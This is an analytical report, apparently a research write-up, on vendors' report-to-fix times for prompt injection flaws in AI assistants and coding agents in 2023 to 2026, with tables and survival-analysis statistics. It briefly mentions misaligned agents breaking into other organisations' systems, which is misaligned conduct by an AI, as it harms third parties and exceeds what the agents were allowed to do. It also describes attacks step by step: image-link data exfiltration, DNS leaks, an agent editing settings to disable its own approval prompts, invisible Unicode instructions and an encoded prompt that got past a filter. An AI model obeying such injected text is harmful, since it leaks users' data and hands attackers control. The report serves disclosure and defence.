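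On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review prompted by the Medicare case. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That article's headline overstates this by saying that Australia will require reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government kept the review's findings private, so they can't be used to check the timeline.

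OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company would already notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" of any misaligned activity it detected. Under that promise, or any rule whose deadline also starts at detection, a developer that never searched its old logs would not have to report activity it had missed in them.

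### Affected parties as finders

None of these cases is known to have started with a bounty claim, whereas security researchers received nearly all the credits in the Claude Code advisories. A researcher can attack a copy of a released product and film the result, but can't rerun a developer's internal test. The evidence is also split between the affected organisation, which sees strange activity on its servers but doesn't know the source, and the developer, which has the agent's logs but may not be reading them. The Nightingale Collective could get around this because the wiki's edit history was public.

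The coding scheme proposed earlier counts victims as outsiders. The first to notice is known, at least provisionally, in four of the seven rows. Two were outsiders, one was a developer and one was a government institute. With only four cases, reclassifying one would change the outsiders' share by 25 percentage points, so the share means very little.

The table also covers only a small share of the incidents. By October, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. If OpenAI's own review uncovered most of those, developers would have found the large majority of incidents on a full list. Detection times would probably be longer too, because searching old logs turns up cases that nobody noticed at the time.

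## Measuring the time from report to fix

Many failures begin with a bug report, from which the time to a fix can be measured, but the 2026 cases in which agents broke into other people's systems have no such report. Between 2023 and 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published usable dates for one flaw in nine products. These cases are old and all come from one finder. But because the finder and the flaw stay the same, it is easier to see how much the vendors differed and how much the result depends on which dates someone picks.

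### Five dates

A case can have up to five dates that matter:

- Report: the finder sends the vendor a private description of the failure.
- Acknowledgement: the vendor's staff confirm that the failure is real. An automatic receipt doesn't count.
- First mitigation: a partial repair takes effect in at least one version of the product.
- Complete fix: the reported attack stops working in every version the vendor offers, including phone and desktop apps.
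- Publication: anyone makes the details public.

Report-to-fix time is the time from the report to the complete fix. Outsiders often have to use a different end date, because vendors rarely announce the day a hosted product changed.

Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* gives an unusually full timeline. Rehberger reported a data leak in Vertex AI's Generative AI Studio, a Google tool for trying out models, on 30 August 2023. Google accepted it as a security issue 22 minutes later and paid him a reward on 16 September, day 17. When he asked about the fix on 19 October, day 50, Google confirmed that it was in place. Rehberger thought Google had made the change a few weeks earlier, probably around the time of the reward. The measured time is therefore 22 minutes, about 17 days or 50 days, depending on whether it ends at the acknowledgement, the probable fix or the confirmation. Because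 the exact date of the fix is unknown, it is safest to record the time to fix as at most 50 days.

Rehberger had also reported a leak in Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 19 September. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, he asked about that one on 19 October as well, because he wanted to show it at a conference, and Google confirmed that fix too. The times for Bard (30 days) and Vertex AI (50 days) are both counted to the day he asked, so they differ only because he made the two reports 20 days apart.

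It helps to record two end dates for every case: the last day the attack was seen to work and the first day somebody found that it no longer did. The closer together these dates are, the more precise the estimate of the time from report to fix. Without the first date, the estimate is only an upper limit.

### Leaking data through an image

The flaw is a way to get private data out of a chat. Assistants usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. A picture in Markdown is written as a web address with punctuation around it, and the chat window fetches and displays whatever is at that address.

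Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes the attack on Microsoft's assistant, which could read the web page the user had open:

1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page, for example in a comment or an advertisement.
2. The user opens the page and starts chatting. Bing Chat reads the page, including the instructions.
3. The model follows them and writes an image link. The address points to the attacker's server and ends with a summary of the page and the conversation, plus any passwords on the page.
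4. The chat window tries to load the image. To do so, the browser sends the whole address to the attacker's server, which now has the data.

The user doesn't have to click on anything, and no picture needs to exist at the address. Rehberger's instructions told Bing Chat to wait two more turns before writing the image link, to show how much control an attacker would have over the assistant. In a later attack on Google AI Studio, he leaked a set of employees' performance reviews one by one by having the assistant load a transparent, one-pixel-wide image for each uploaded file.

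The attack works only if the model obeys text from a stranger and the chat window loads images from any address. No vendor can reliably prevent the first, but ordinary code can stop the second. Although the model remains open to prompt injection, that fix closes this route on a specific date, so the flaw is well suited to measuring the time from report to fix.

### Nine products

Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) lists eleven products in which he found and reported the leak. Nine have usable dates. The exceptions are the August 2024 leak in AI Studio, for which his account gives no report date, and Discord, for which he cites only a conference talk. The table is this report's own tally from his write-ups and counts days from the date he reported each leak.

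| Product | Reported | Acknowledged | Fix in place | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | Day 6 | Day 14 | Users must click to see an image |
| Google Bard | 19 September 2023 | No date | By day 30 | Unclear, possibly a filter |
| Google Colab AI | 29 November 2023 | No date | Day 33 to 63 | Images no longer leak data |
| Google Vertex AI | 30 August 2023 | Day 0 | By day 50 | Images and links stay as text |
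| Azure AI Playground | 24 July 2023 | No date | Day 51 | A space breaks the image notation |
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | No date | Day 68 | Images load only from a few Microsoft domains |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | Day 10 | By day 108 | Images no longer load |
| Google NotebookLM | 4 December 2023 | No date | Day 136 or 137 | No details |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | No date | About day 255, in part | The web app checks each address first |

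Some of these figures are more exact than others. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* gives exact dates for the report, validation and closure. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* gives exact dates for the Azure report and the completed fix but not for an acknowledgement, and adds that Microsoft was developing the fix by 1 September, day 39. The figure for Colab, an assistant for writing code in notebooks, is a range because Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) says only that Google closed the ticket in January. GitHub confirmed its fix eleven days after Rehberger asked, so 108 days is again an upper limit.

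For NotebookLM, which answers questions about a user's documents, the two end dates are close together. Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* reports that the attack still worked a few days before Rehberger published it on day 132. His note about the fix is dated 19 April 2024, but Willison dates the fix to 18 April.

The ChatGPT mitigation was harder to date. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* and *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* both say that Rehberger reported the leak on 9 April 2023 and that OpenAI ruled it "won't fix", but neither dates the ruling. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* later described OpenAI's mitigation as starting "today". Willison (2023), in a post of the same title, linked to it on 21 December, 256 days after the report. The Embrace The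 Red post also gives the current iPhone app version as 1.2023.347. If 347 is the day of the year, which seems likely, that version dates from 13 December, day 248, so the mitigation arrived between day 248 and day 256.

Rehberger had reported the same flaw to Microsoft one day before he reported it to OpenAI. Microsoft fixed it in 68 days, while OpenAI took about 255 days to fix part of it. This is the closest the record comes to a fair comparison of two vendors. Ranking all the vendors this way would be a mistake, because fix times vary widely even within one company. Google's ranged from at most 30 days to 136 across four products, and Rehberger complained that Google had assessed, fixed and rewarded similar findings differently.

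The products also differed in how exposed they were. Bard already restricted images to Google's own domains, so Rehberger had to build a collection point on one of them. Vertex AI's studio and the Azure playground couldn't yet fetch outside content, so a victim would have had to paste in the malicious text. He rated both as medium severity. Those two don't meet the inclusion rule for tool-using assistants, and are included only because they had the same flaw and fix as the others.

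### Why the work took so long

Programming probably took up only a small part of the time from report to fix. As far as Rehberger could tell, Microsoft fixed the Azure problem by inserting a space between two brackets. He also argued in *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, on Embrace The Red, that a fix for ChatGPT in April 2023 would have been straightforward and cheap.

The fixes that followed publicity support him. Google repaired NotebookLM within five days of his post, after more than four months without a mitigation. According to Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio*, Google's official intake gave him no timeline for a fix, so he tagged the Google employee Logan Kilpatrick on the social network X. The fix came within 24 hours. In a third case, Kai Greshake and the company PromptArmor reported the image leak to Writer.com, a writing assistant for businesses, on 29 November 2023. Writer replied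 on day 6 that it didn't consider this a security issue. Willison linked to the published findings on day 16, and by day 19 the leak appeared to be closed.

Publicity didn't always speed up a fix. On 14 April 2023, five days after Rehberger's private report to OpenAI, Willison linked to a public account of the same ChatGPT leak that another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, had written. The leak was public knowledge for about eight months before OpenAI visibly responded. OpenAI may have had reasons to move carefully, since blocking images outright would have removed a feature that users wanted. Still, most of the other vendors restricted images in some way in less than a third of that time.

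### One end date, two averages

As a smaller example, the times from report to fix were 14 days for Claude, 50 for Vertex AI, 51 for Azure, 68 for Bing Chat, 108 for Copilot Chat and 255 for ChatGPT. The median, halfway between the third and fourth values, is 59.5 days. The mean is 546 / 6 = 91 days.

But the 255 days for ChatGPT only run to the first mitigation, the url_safe check. The check let some data out from the start, and researchers later found ways around it. Rehberger tried 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them still loaded. With those he could leak the word "hi", one letter per image. The iPhone app had no check, and neither did the macOS app when OpenAI released it in 2024.

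Someone who counts only complete fixes might therefore drop ChatGPT, which would lower the mean from 91 days to 58 and the median from 59.5 to 51. The vendors would then look faster because the calculation leaves out the slowest one, which hadn't finished its fix.

Keeping ChatGPT in the data is more honest, even without an end date for its fix. A complete fix needed at least 255 days, so the true mean is at least 91 days. The median stays at 59.5 days whether OpenAI took 255 days or 2,000, so it is the better average for this kind of data. For all nine products, with ChatGPT again counted at 255 days, the median is between 51 and 63 days and the mean is between 83 and 86, depending on when in January Google fixed Colab.

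### Open cases

The ChatGPT failure is an open case, meaning that it was reported but not completely fixed by the date of counting. A failure in Google Docs was open for longer. Rehberger reported on 22 June 2023 that hidden text in a document could make Google Docs' AI features produce a scam message with a phone number to call. *Trust No AI* lists the problem as unresolved in December 2024, at least 528 days later.

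Cases can also be open simply because they are new. If someone had drawn up the list of nine on 31 December 2023, Copilot Chat would have been missing, because Rehberger hadn't reported it yet. Vendors had fixed five of the other eight, after 14, 30, 50, 51 and 68 days. Three were still open: NotebookLM after 27 days, Colab after 32 (assuming Google fixed it when it closed the ticket) and ChatGPT after 266.

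The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use for survival times, counts each case only for as long as it was observed. Dropping the open cases would suggest that vendors fix everything within 68 days, and counting them as never fixed would be premature for the NotebookLM and Colab cases, which had been open for only about a month.

It works through the days on which a fix arrived. On each of them, n is the number of cases that had lasted that long without a fix and were still under observation, and d is the number fixed that day. The share of those cases that stayed open is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated probability S(t) that a case is still open after t days:

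S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all fix days up to t

| Day | Fixed | n | Share staying open | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Claude | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 30 | Bard | 6 | 5/6 | 72.9% |
| 50 | Vertex AI | 4 | 3/4 | 54.7% |
| 51 | Azure | 3 | 2/3 | 36.5% |
| 68 | Bing Chat | 2 | 1/2 | 18.2% |

Between day 14 and day 30, n falls by two. The Claude failure was fixed, and the NotebookLM failure had been open for only 27 days, so its status on day 30 was not yet known. Colab drops out on day 32 for the same reason as NotebookLM. ChatGPT remains in the count to the end, so the estimate never reaches zero.

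The estimated median is 51 days, the first day on which S(t) is below one half. The estimated chance of a fix within 100 days is about 82%. Google later fixed Colab by day 63 and NotebookLM on day 136 or 137, so vendors fixed six of the eight cases (75%) within 100 days. Dropping the open cases would have given a prediction of 100%, and treating them as never fixed would have given 63%. The 82% estimate was closer than either, though with only eight cases, some of that closeness is luck.

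The method assumes that a case removed from the list before it is fixed would have progressed like those that remain. That is reasonable for a case reported recently, but not for one ruled "won't fix", because the vendor has said it doesn't intend to fix it. If OpenAI had made its ruling on day 20 (an invented date) and ChatGPT had been removed from the list that day, the estimated share of unfixed cases would fall to zero on day 68, as if vendors had fixed every case by then. Cases with such a ruling should stay in the list as open until the date of counting. The ruling may also turn out not to be final, as happened with ChatGPT and Writer.com.

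### How long ordinary software takes

For comparison, Lbath and colleagues measured repair times in ordinary software in a November 2026 preprint that is not yet peer-reviewed. Their main source was the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to produce a fix. They sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days. The figure for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but it is based on six weeks of data and 28 cases.

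Google fixes reported problems in its Chrome browser faster. For outsiders' reports, the median time to a fix was 50 days between 2020 and 2023. It had dropped to 44 by 2025, and in 2026 it ranged from 36 to 45. Reports that named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days.

| Software | Period | Median days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Initiative, many vendors | 2016 to 2026, by year | 96 to 119 |
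| Chrome, outside reports | 2020 to 2023 | 50 |
| Chrome, outside reports | 2026 | 36 to 45 |
| Nine assistants with the image leak | 2023 to 2024 | 51 to 63 |

The Zero Day Initiative's medians cover only the cases that vendors fixed, so they have the same gap as the list without ChatGPT. The size of that gap depends on how reports arrive. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 58% to 94% of the reports from programmes that select their findings carefully, but only 5% to 26% of reports sent in bulk. If a vendor never fixes half of the reports it receives, the median repair time across all its reports is undefined. The Zero Day Initiative also measures to the release date, which may be some days after the vendor has a patch ready.

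Ordinary software also gets partial fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which failed to remove the vulnerability completely. Some of the cases counted as fixed in the medians for ordinary software were presumably partial fixes like ChatGPT's.

Fixes to hosted assistants ought to be quicker than any of this. The vendor runs the software on its own servers and can change it for everyone at once, without preparing patches for several old versions or waiting for a scheduled release, and users have nothing to install. Installation can be the slowest step for ordinary programs on company computers. According to research that Lbath and colleagues cite, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. Report-to-fix time leaves out this delay, so the medians understate how much longer users of installed software remain exposed.

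This advantage disappears when the fix has to be made in the user's app. OpenAI put its image check in the web app, so every other app needed its own version, and the phone and Mac apps lacked one. GitHub Copilot Chat, a code editor extension, took the longest to fix of the three Microsoft products, though a single case is weak evidence.

Six of the nine assistants were fixed in less than 96 days, the Zero Day Initiative's lowest yearly median. Chrome is probably the more demanding comparison, because it is one product, its owner can send updates automatically, and the figures cover reports from outsiders. Its median of 50 days in 2020 to 2023 was about the same as the median for the nine assistants, or slightly shorter, even though Chrome's figure covers all kinds of vulnerability and some of the assistants needed little more than a rule about which images to load.

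## Fix times for agents and connected assistants in 2025 and 2026

The image leaks of 2023 and 2024 exposed whatever was in a conversation. By 2025 Rehberger was mostly testing coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's machine or in a cloud workspace, so a similar flaw could let an attacker take control of the whole computer. He published the results almost daily in August 2025 as the Month of AI Bugs. In his announcement, *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (Embrace The Red, 2025), he wrote that many vendors had quickly fixed the flaws he reported, some within days, but that others had ignored his reports for months and a few had stopped answering him.

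Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. The table below uses 18 of them, covering nine products, and adds seven cases from other finders. It leaves out the posts on ChatGPT, Codex, OpenHands, Manus and Cline, among others, so it can't show the fix rate for the whole series.

### Twenty-five dated cases

The table is this report's own tally. Each row is one failure that seems to have needed its own repair, which for Rehberger's findings means one row per post. Dates are in 2025 unless the table gives another year. "At most" means the fix was in place by a known date but may have arrived earlier. A plus sign means the failure was still open after that many days, on the last date with evidence.

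| Product and flaw | Finder | Reported | Fix in place | Days | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, session takeover | CAISI | July | Within one business day | About 1 | Fixed |
| Amp, agent changes its own settings | Rehberger | Early July | Within a few days | A few | Fixed |
| Claude Code, leak through DNS | Rehberger | 26 May | 6 June | 11 | Fixed |
| Amazon Q, commands run through find | Rehberger | 4 July | 17 July | 13 | Fixed |
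| Kiro, agent changes its own settings | Rehberger | 15 July | 1 August | 17 | Fixed in one mode |
| Amazon Q, leak through DNS | Rehberger | 5 July | 29 July | 24 | Fixed |
| Cursor, leak through diagrams | Rehberger | 30 June | 29 July | 29 | Fixed, but see below |
| Amazon Q, hidden text | Rehberger | 5 July | By 8 August | At most 34 | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot, agent changes its own settings | Rehberger | 29 June | 12 August | 44 | Fixed |
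| Gemini CLI Action, leaked keys | Guan | October | By November | At most 60 | Fixed |
| Amp, hidden text | Rehberger | 14 June | By 16 August | At most 63 | Fixed |
| Amp, leak through images | Rehberger | 14 June | By 17 August | At most 64 | Fixed |
| Gemini, invites and emails | Nassi and colleagues | 22 February | By 26 June | At most 124 | Mitigated |
| Gemini, leak through browsing | Tenable | 16 April | By 30 September | At most 167 | Fixed |
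| Gemini, leak through search personalisation | Tenable | 4 April | By 30 September | At most 179 | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot Agent, leaked keys | Guan | February 2026 | No full fix by April 2026 | 32+ | Open |
| Qodo Gen, leaked files | HiddenLayer | 1 August | None known by 18 September | 48+ | Open |
| Jules, hidden text | Rehberger | 26 May | None by 15 August | 81+ | Open |
| Jules, data leaks | Rehberger | 21 May | No full fix by 13 August | 84+ | Open |
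| Windsurf, planted memories | Rehberger | 30 May | None by 22 August | 84+ | Open |
| Windsurf, hidden text | Rehberger | 30 May | None by 23 August | 85+ | Open |
| Devin, remote control | Rehberger | 6 April | None known by August | 120+ | Open |
| Devin, data leaks | Rehberger | 6 April | None known by August | 120+ | Open |
| Devin, files exposed to the internet | Rehberger | 6 April | None known by August | 120+ | Open |
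| Windsurf, data leaks | Rehberger | 30 May | None by 23 October | 146+ | Open |

Some publication dates are based on a post's position in the series. The position matches the day in August for every post that Willison dates in *The Summer of Johann*.

For three of Amazon's four cases, the table uses the release dates in AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). Rehberger wrote that the fix for Kiro, Amazon's code editor, was in place by 5 August, four days after the release date. AWS acknowledged that the attack worked in both Autopilot and Supervised mode, but the new version asks for confirmation only in Supervised mode. The 17 days for Kiro are therefore the time to a first mitigation, as defined earlier.

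The last Windsurf row combines evidence from several finders because one change would probably have closed all the routes they reported. In September 2025 Tenable (2025) suggested that Windsurf ask for approval before its agent reads a web address, which Rehberger also recommended. Cybersecurity Help's *Prompt Injection in Windsurf* (2025) still listed no patch for Tenable's finding on 23 October. A few days earlier, HiddenLayer (2025) had published a similar leak after 77 days without a reply.

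The dates for Guan's two cases are exact only to the month and come from VibeCodeHQ, a secondary source. The table has no row for Anthropic's fix after Guan's report on Claude Code Security Review because the date of that fix is unknown.

### The median and the vendors

The median fix time for Rehberger's 18 cases is between 37 and 64 days. This median is the more useful one because one person reported all the cases and every open case had lasted at least 81 days. It is halfway between the ninth and tenth values when the cases are sorted by fix time, with the open ones last. Those two values are 63 and 64 days if the three fixes marked "at most" arrived on the last possible day, and 29 and 44 days if they arrived immediately.

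For all 25 cases, the figure is between 24 and 124 days. This range is too wide to be of much use because most of the added cases have imprecise dates, especially the three Gemini assistant fixes.

Rehberger's median also depends on how many flaws he reported in each product. If each of the nine products counts once, represented by its middle case, the median falls to between 29 and 44 days.

Results differed by product, so neither figure describes what users of a particular product could expect. For six of the nine products, the vendor had fixed or mitigated every case in the table by day 64. For the other three (Devin, Jules and Windsurf), Rehberger knew of no complete fix for any case after at least 81 days. Willison was alarmed by how many of the flaws remained unfixed.

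| Vendor | Cases | Fixed or mitigated | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | About 1 |
| Sourcegraph (Amp) | 3 | 3 | A few in one case, at most 64 in the others |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Amazon | 4 | 4 | 13 to 34 |
| Cursor | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| Microsoft, including GitHub | 2 | 1 | 44, and 32+ for the open case |
| Google | 6 | 4 | At most 60 to 179, and 81+ for the open cases |
| Qodo | 1 | 0 | 48+ |
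| Windsurf | 3 | 0 | 84+ |
| Cognition (Devin) | 3 | 0 | 120+ |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor each have only one case, which they fixed, so their order in the table means little. The contrast between Amazon and Cognition is more informative because each received several reports from the same finder. But each company received its reports within a short period, so how busy or well staffed it was at the time could explain much of the difference.

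### Comparison with earlier and ordinary software

These fix times of 37 to 64 days overlap with the 51 to 63 days for the nine image leaks of 2023 and 2024. There is no clear sign that vendors got faster, though the later flaws were different and often more serious.

Counting only the ten cases with fixes gives a much shorter median, between 12 and 27 days. This is well below Chrome's 44 days in 2025 and the Zero Day Initiative's yearly medians of 96 to 119 days. The Zero Day Initiative's medians also cover only fixed cases, which makes this the natural comparison, but it leaves out the eight of the 18 cases that are open.

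Vendors had fixed 10 of Rehberger's 18 findings (56%), just below the fix rates of 58% to 94% that Lbath and colleagues found for programmes that select their reports carefully. The eventual share is probably higher, because Rehberger's follow-up was short and a flaw fixed in September 2025 still counts as open in most of these rows.

The public record is also missing some slow cases. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes attacks that ran code through three popular agents by adding options to commands the agents could run without approval. Trail of Bits withheld the product names because disclosure was still under way. A table of vendors can't include cases like these until someone names the product, and by then many have a fix.

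Microsoft's two rows are both for GitHub's coding products. The sample includes no AI browsers, and it leaves out three failures in Microsoft's Copilot, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), Reprompt and SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). It is therefore better evidence about coding agents than about assistants that read office email.

For several newer cases, press coverage confirms a fix without saying how long it took. SC Media describes how Salt Labs researchers got past the defences of Manus, an agent with access to users' other services. Manus flagged a malicious prompt in an email as suspicious, but when the researchers encoded it with JSFuck, an unusual way of disguising JavaScript, Manus decoded the script and ran it on its server before the security checks could fully intervene. Meta patched the flaw through its bounty programme, but the article doesn't give the date of the report or the fix. TechNadu's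 *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* reports that OpenAI fully fixed a flaw in all the affected Codex applications, but it gives no timeline.

A listed solution may not be a fix. Tenable (2026) reported a flaw in the assistant for BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, on 16 December 2025. An attacker could put instructions in a shared canvas and wait for someone else to message the canvas's assistant, which then copied that person's data into the canvas. Under "Solution", Tenable says that Google added a warning to the interface. Using the date of that warning as the end date would measure the time to a mitigation rather than a fix.

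### One flaw at several vendors

The 2025 cases include the same few mistakes in different products, which makes it possible to compare vendors on similar work.

One mistake was a list of commands that Anthropic's coding agent could run without asking for permission. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger found the list and asked Claude to look for dangerous entries. Claude identified ping and three similar commands, all of which use DNS to look up the internet address for a name. The lookup ends at a server that the name's owner controls. An attacker can hide instructions in a source file that make the agent take a secret key, put it at the front of a name the attacker owns, and ping that name. The key then appears in the attacker's server log.

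Claude refused to contact addresses well known from security testing, but it accepted one of Rehberger's own. He proposed removing the four commands from the list, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in 11 days. Amazon Q had the same problem with ping and dig. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger proposed the same change, and AWS released it after 24 days.

Mindgard, another security company, found the ping leak in a third coding agent, Cline, later that August. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) gives 27 August as the report date and 18 November as the publication date. Abinaya, an editor at Cyber Security News, reported that Cline added mitigations in version 3.35.0 and that Mindgard considered the response slow. The case can't go in the table without a release date for that version, but Cline probably took longer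 than Anthropic or Amazon to fix much the same flaw.

A second mistake let agents change the settings that were supposed to restrain them. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains the attack:

1. A programmer asks Copilot about a file that contains hidden instructions.
2. Copilot follows them and adds one line to a settings file in the project, which it can do without approval.
3. That line turns off all requests for approval.
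4. Copilot runs the attacker's command on the programmer's machine.

Sourcegraph fixed this type of flaw in Amp within a few days. AWS took 17 days to fix it in Kiro, which Rehberger had tested on the day of its release, and Microsoft took 44 days to fix it in Copilot. A few weeks after Rehberger's report, Microsoft told him it was already tracking the problem, and two other researchers also appear to have found it. If either of them reported it before Rehberger did, Microsoft took longer than 44 days from the first report.

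Microsoft may have taken longer partly because the repair was larger. Rehberger had found other settings files that Copilot could misuse, and he thought the agent shouldn't be able to modify files without approval. But Kiro needed similar changes, and fix times varied widely among vendors with the same flaw, so the flaw alone doesn't explain the differences.

### Model weaknesses with ordinary fixes

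Some models follow instructions written in Unicode Tag characters, which most programs don't display. A programmer sees an empty file or a harmless bug report, while the model reads a command. The weakness is in how the model handles text, so one might expect it to take much longer to fix than a mistake in a list of commands.

Rehberger reported to Google on 22 February 2024 that Gemini models followed instructions hidden in invisible characters, and Google accepted the report as a valid bug. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Google's coding agent Jules still followed such instructions on 15 August 2025, 540 days later. The attack had become more reliable because newer Gemini models were better at reading the characters.

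Amazon Q had the same weakness because it uses Anthropic's models. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* argued that developers using those models had to deal with the problem themselves because, as far as Rehberger knew, Anthropic didn't intend to change the models. AWS reported the flaw resolved within 34 days. Sourcegraph also dealt with it in Amp by cleaning the text before the model received it, which Rehberger called simple and effective.

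How quickly a problem was fixed therefore depended on whether the product's developer could fix it without changing the model. A program can easily find and remove invisible characters, but an attacker can still write the same instructions in ordinary, visible English, which has no such marker.

### Hosted agents were slower in this sample

Rehberger reported 13 flaws in installed tools, and vendors fixed ten of them. He also reported five flaws in the hosted agents Devin and Jules, but did not report a complete fix for any of them. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, since hosted agents ought to get fixes sooner than installed software.

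Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's reports about Devin within days but didn't answer his questions about a fix for at least 120 days. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, he described a bug report on GitHub that sent Devin to his website. Devin downloaded a program there, ran into a permission error, changed the permission and ran the program, which gave Rehberger control of the machine. His recommendations included blocking outgoing connections by default.

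ChatGPT agent is also hosted, and OpenAI says it fixed the problems CAISI found within one business day. Hosting makes such a quick repair possible, but the vendor still has to prioritize the work. Five cases from two products are too few to suggest that hosting slows repairs.

Release schedules delay some finished fixes. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* reports that Cursor resolved a leak in seven days but held the fix for its next major version, which came out 22 days later. The leak worked like the earlier image leaks, but with the image inside a diagram. On 11 August 2025, Google told Tenable that the fixes for another Gemini flaw were also written and awaiting release (Tenable, 2025).

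GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, published a record on 3 October of the same kind of leak through Cursor's diagrams in versions up to 1.6, although Cursor had released its first fix in version 1.3. Either that fix was incomplete or a later change undid it. Under the rule proposed earlier, a census would count this as a new failure and keep Cursor's original fix time at 29 days.

### Reports with no clear owner

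Rehberger took a while to find out how to report flaws in Amazon's AI products. He wrote to an email address on Amazon Q's GitHub page, and AWS asked him to resubmit through HackerOne. Its AI products weren't in scope there, and adding them took a few more days. Despite the confusing reporting process, AWS released fixes or mitigations for all four cases within 34 days.

The lack of a reporting channel was a bigger problem at Qodo. HiddenLayer found no security process for the company's coding assistant, Qodo Gen, so it sent its report to the support address. Seven weeks later it had received no reply. The report may never have reached anyone who could fix the flaw.

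Vendors can also assign a report to the wrong category, which can close it without a fix. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* covers an attack by Rehberger that uploaded a user's files from Claude, at up to 30 MB each. Anthropic first classified the report as a "model safety issue" and not a security vulnerability, then acknowledged that such leaks were in scope for reporting.

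Windsurf received Rehberger's reports during a business upheaval in which its chief executive and other core staff left and Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its code. It acknowledged the reports within days, then stopped replying. In October, OX Security contacted Windsurf about known vulnerabilities in the browser software built into its editor, and had received no reply when it published.

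Google then released Antigravity, a code editor based on Windsurf. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger showed that the editor had inherited the same data leaks and still followed instructions in hidden text. After researchers started reporting problems, Google added the problems to a public list of known issues and said its team was working on fixes. Antigravity is a separate product, so its fix time is counted from the new reports, but for anyone who moved from Windsurf, the same leaks had been open since at least May.

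Ownership explains more of these delays than hosting does, but this is hard to test because outsiders usually see only whether a vendor replies. A vendor too busy to fix a flaw may also be too busy to answer. Google had accepted the hidden-text bug and passed it to the product team, but still hadn't fixed it in Jules.

### What publication changed

Windsurf contacted Rehberger in August, after he had started publishing its flaws. According to an update in Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, the company would work on fixes but had no date for them. Tenable's finding was still unpatched two months later.

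Google asked to see the Jules posts in advance. Rehberger sent them about a week before publication and had heard nothing about the status of the fixes when the posts appeared.

Amazon had already fixed the flaws when the posts came out. It had asked Rehberger to wait while it considered a CVE, then decided against one because, in its view, the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* that he found this hard to understand, since Microsoft had assigned a CVE to a Copilot flaw with the same effect. AWS published its bulletin on 7 October, 82 days after it had fixed the first of the flaws, thanking him and citing his posts.

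The bulletin matters because users can learn from it that they should update. AWS had told Rehberger it wouldn't publish an advisory for at least one of the flaws, so his posts probably prompted the bulletin.

These cases are weaker evidence that publicity speeds up fixes than the 2024 NotebookLM case, in which Google fixed the image leak within days of a post. Few of the posts have a later dated update, so they may omit quick fixes made after publication. Private deadlines may also have sped up some of the earlier fixes, but the timelines don't show what vendors would have done without them.

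### Flowise and fixes that users don't install

Flowise is an open-source program that organisations run on their own servers to build AI agents. In September 2025 its maintainers released version 3.0.6 to fix a flaw in the component that connects agents to outside tools. The flaw, rated 10.0 out of 10 for severity, let an attacker run code on the server.

In April 2026 researchers confirmed that attackers were using the flaw. *The Disclosure Vacuum Is a Remediation Vacuum in Disguise* (Münch, 2026) reports that between 12,000 and 15,000 publicly accessible servers were still running unpatched versions. By the usual measure, the flaw had been fixed seven months earlier. The figure counts unpatched servers, rather than servers that attackers broke into, and the share of users who had updated can't be calculated without the total number of installations. A delay of seven months is in line with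 the research on company computers that Lbath and colleagues cite.

Münch argues that failure to install patches is a deeper problem than poor disclosure, because every case study in a recent paper by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, involved a flaw that had a patch, including Flowise and EchoLeak. He co-founded Mondoo, which sells tools for getting patches installed. He is right about Flowise, but the paper leaves out flaws like those in Devin and Windsurf, which had no patch for users to install when Rehberger published them.

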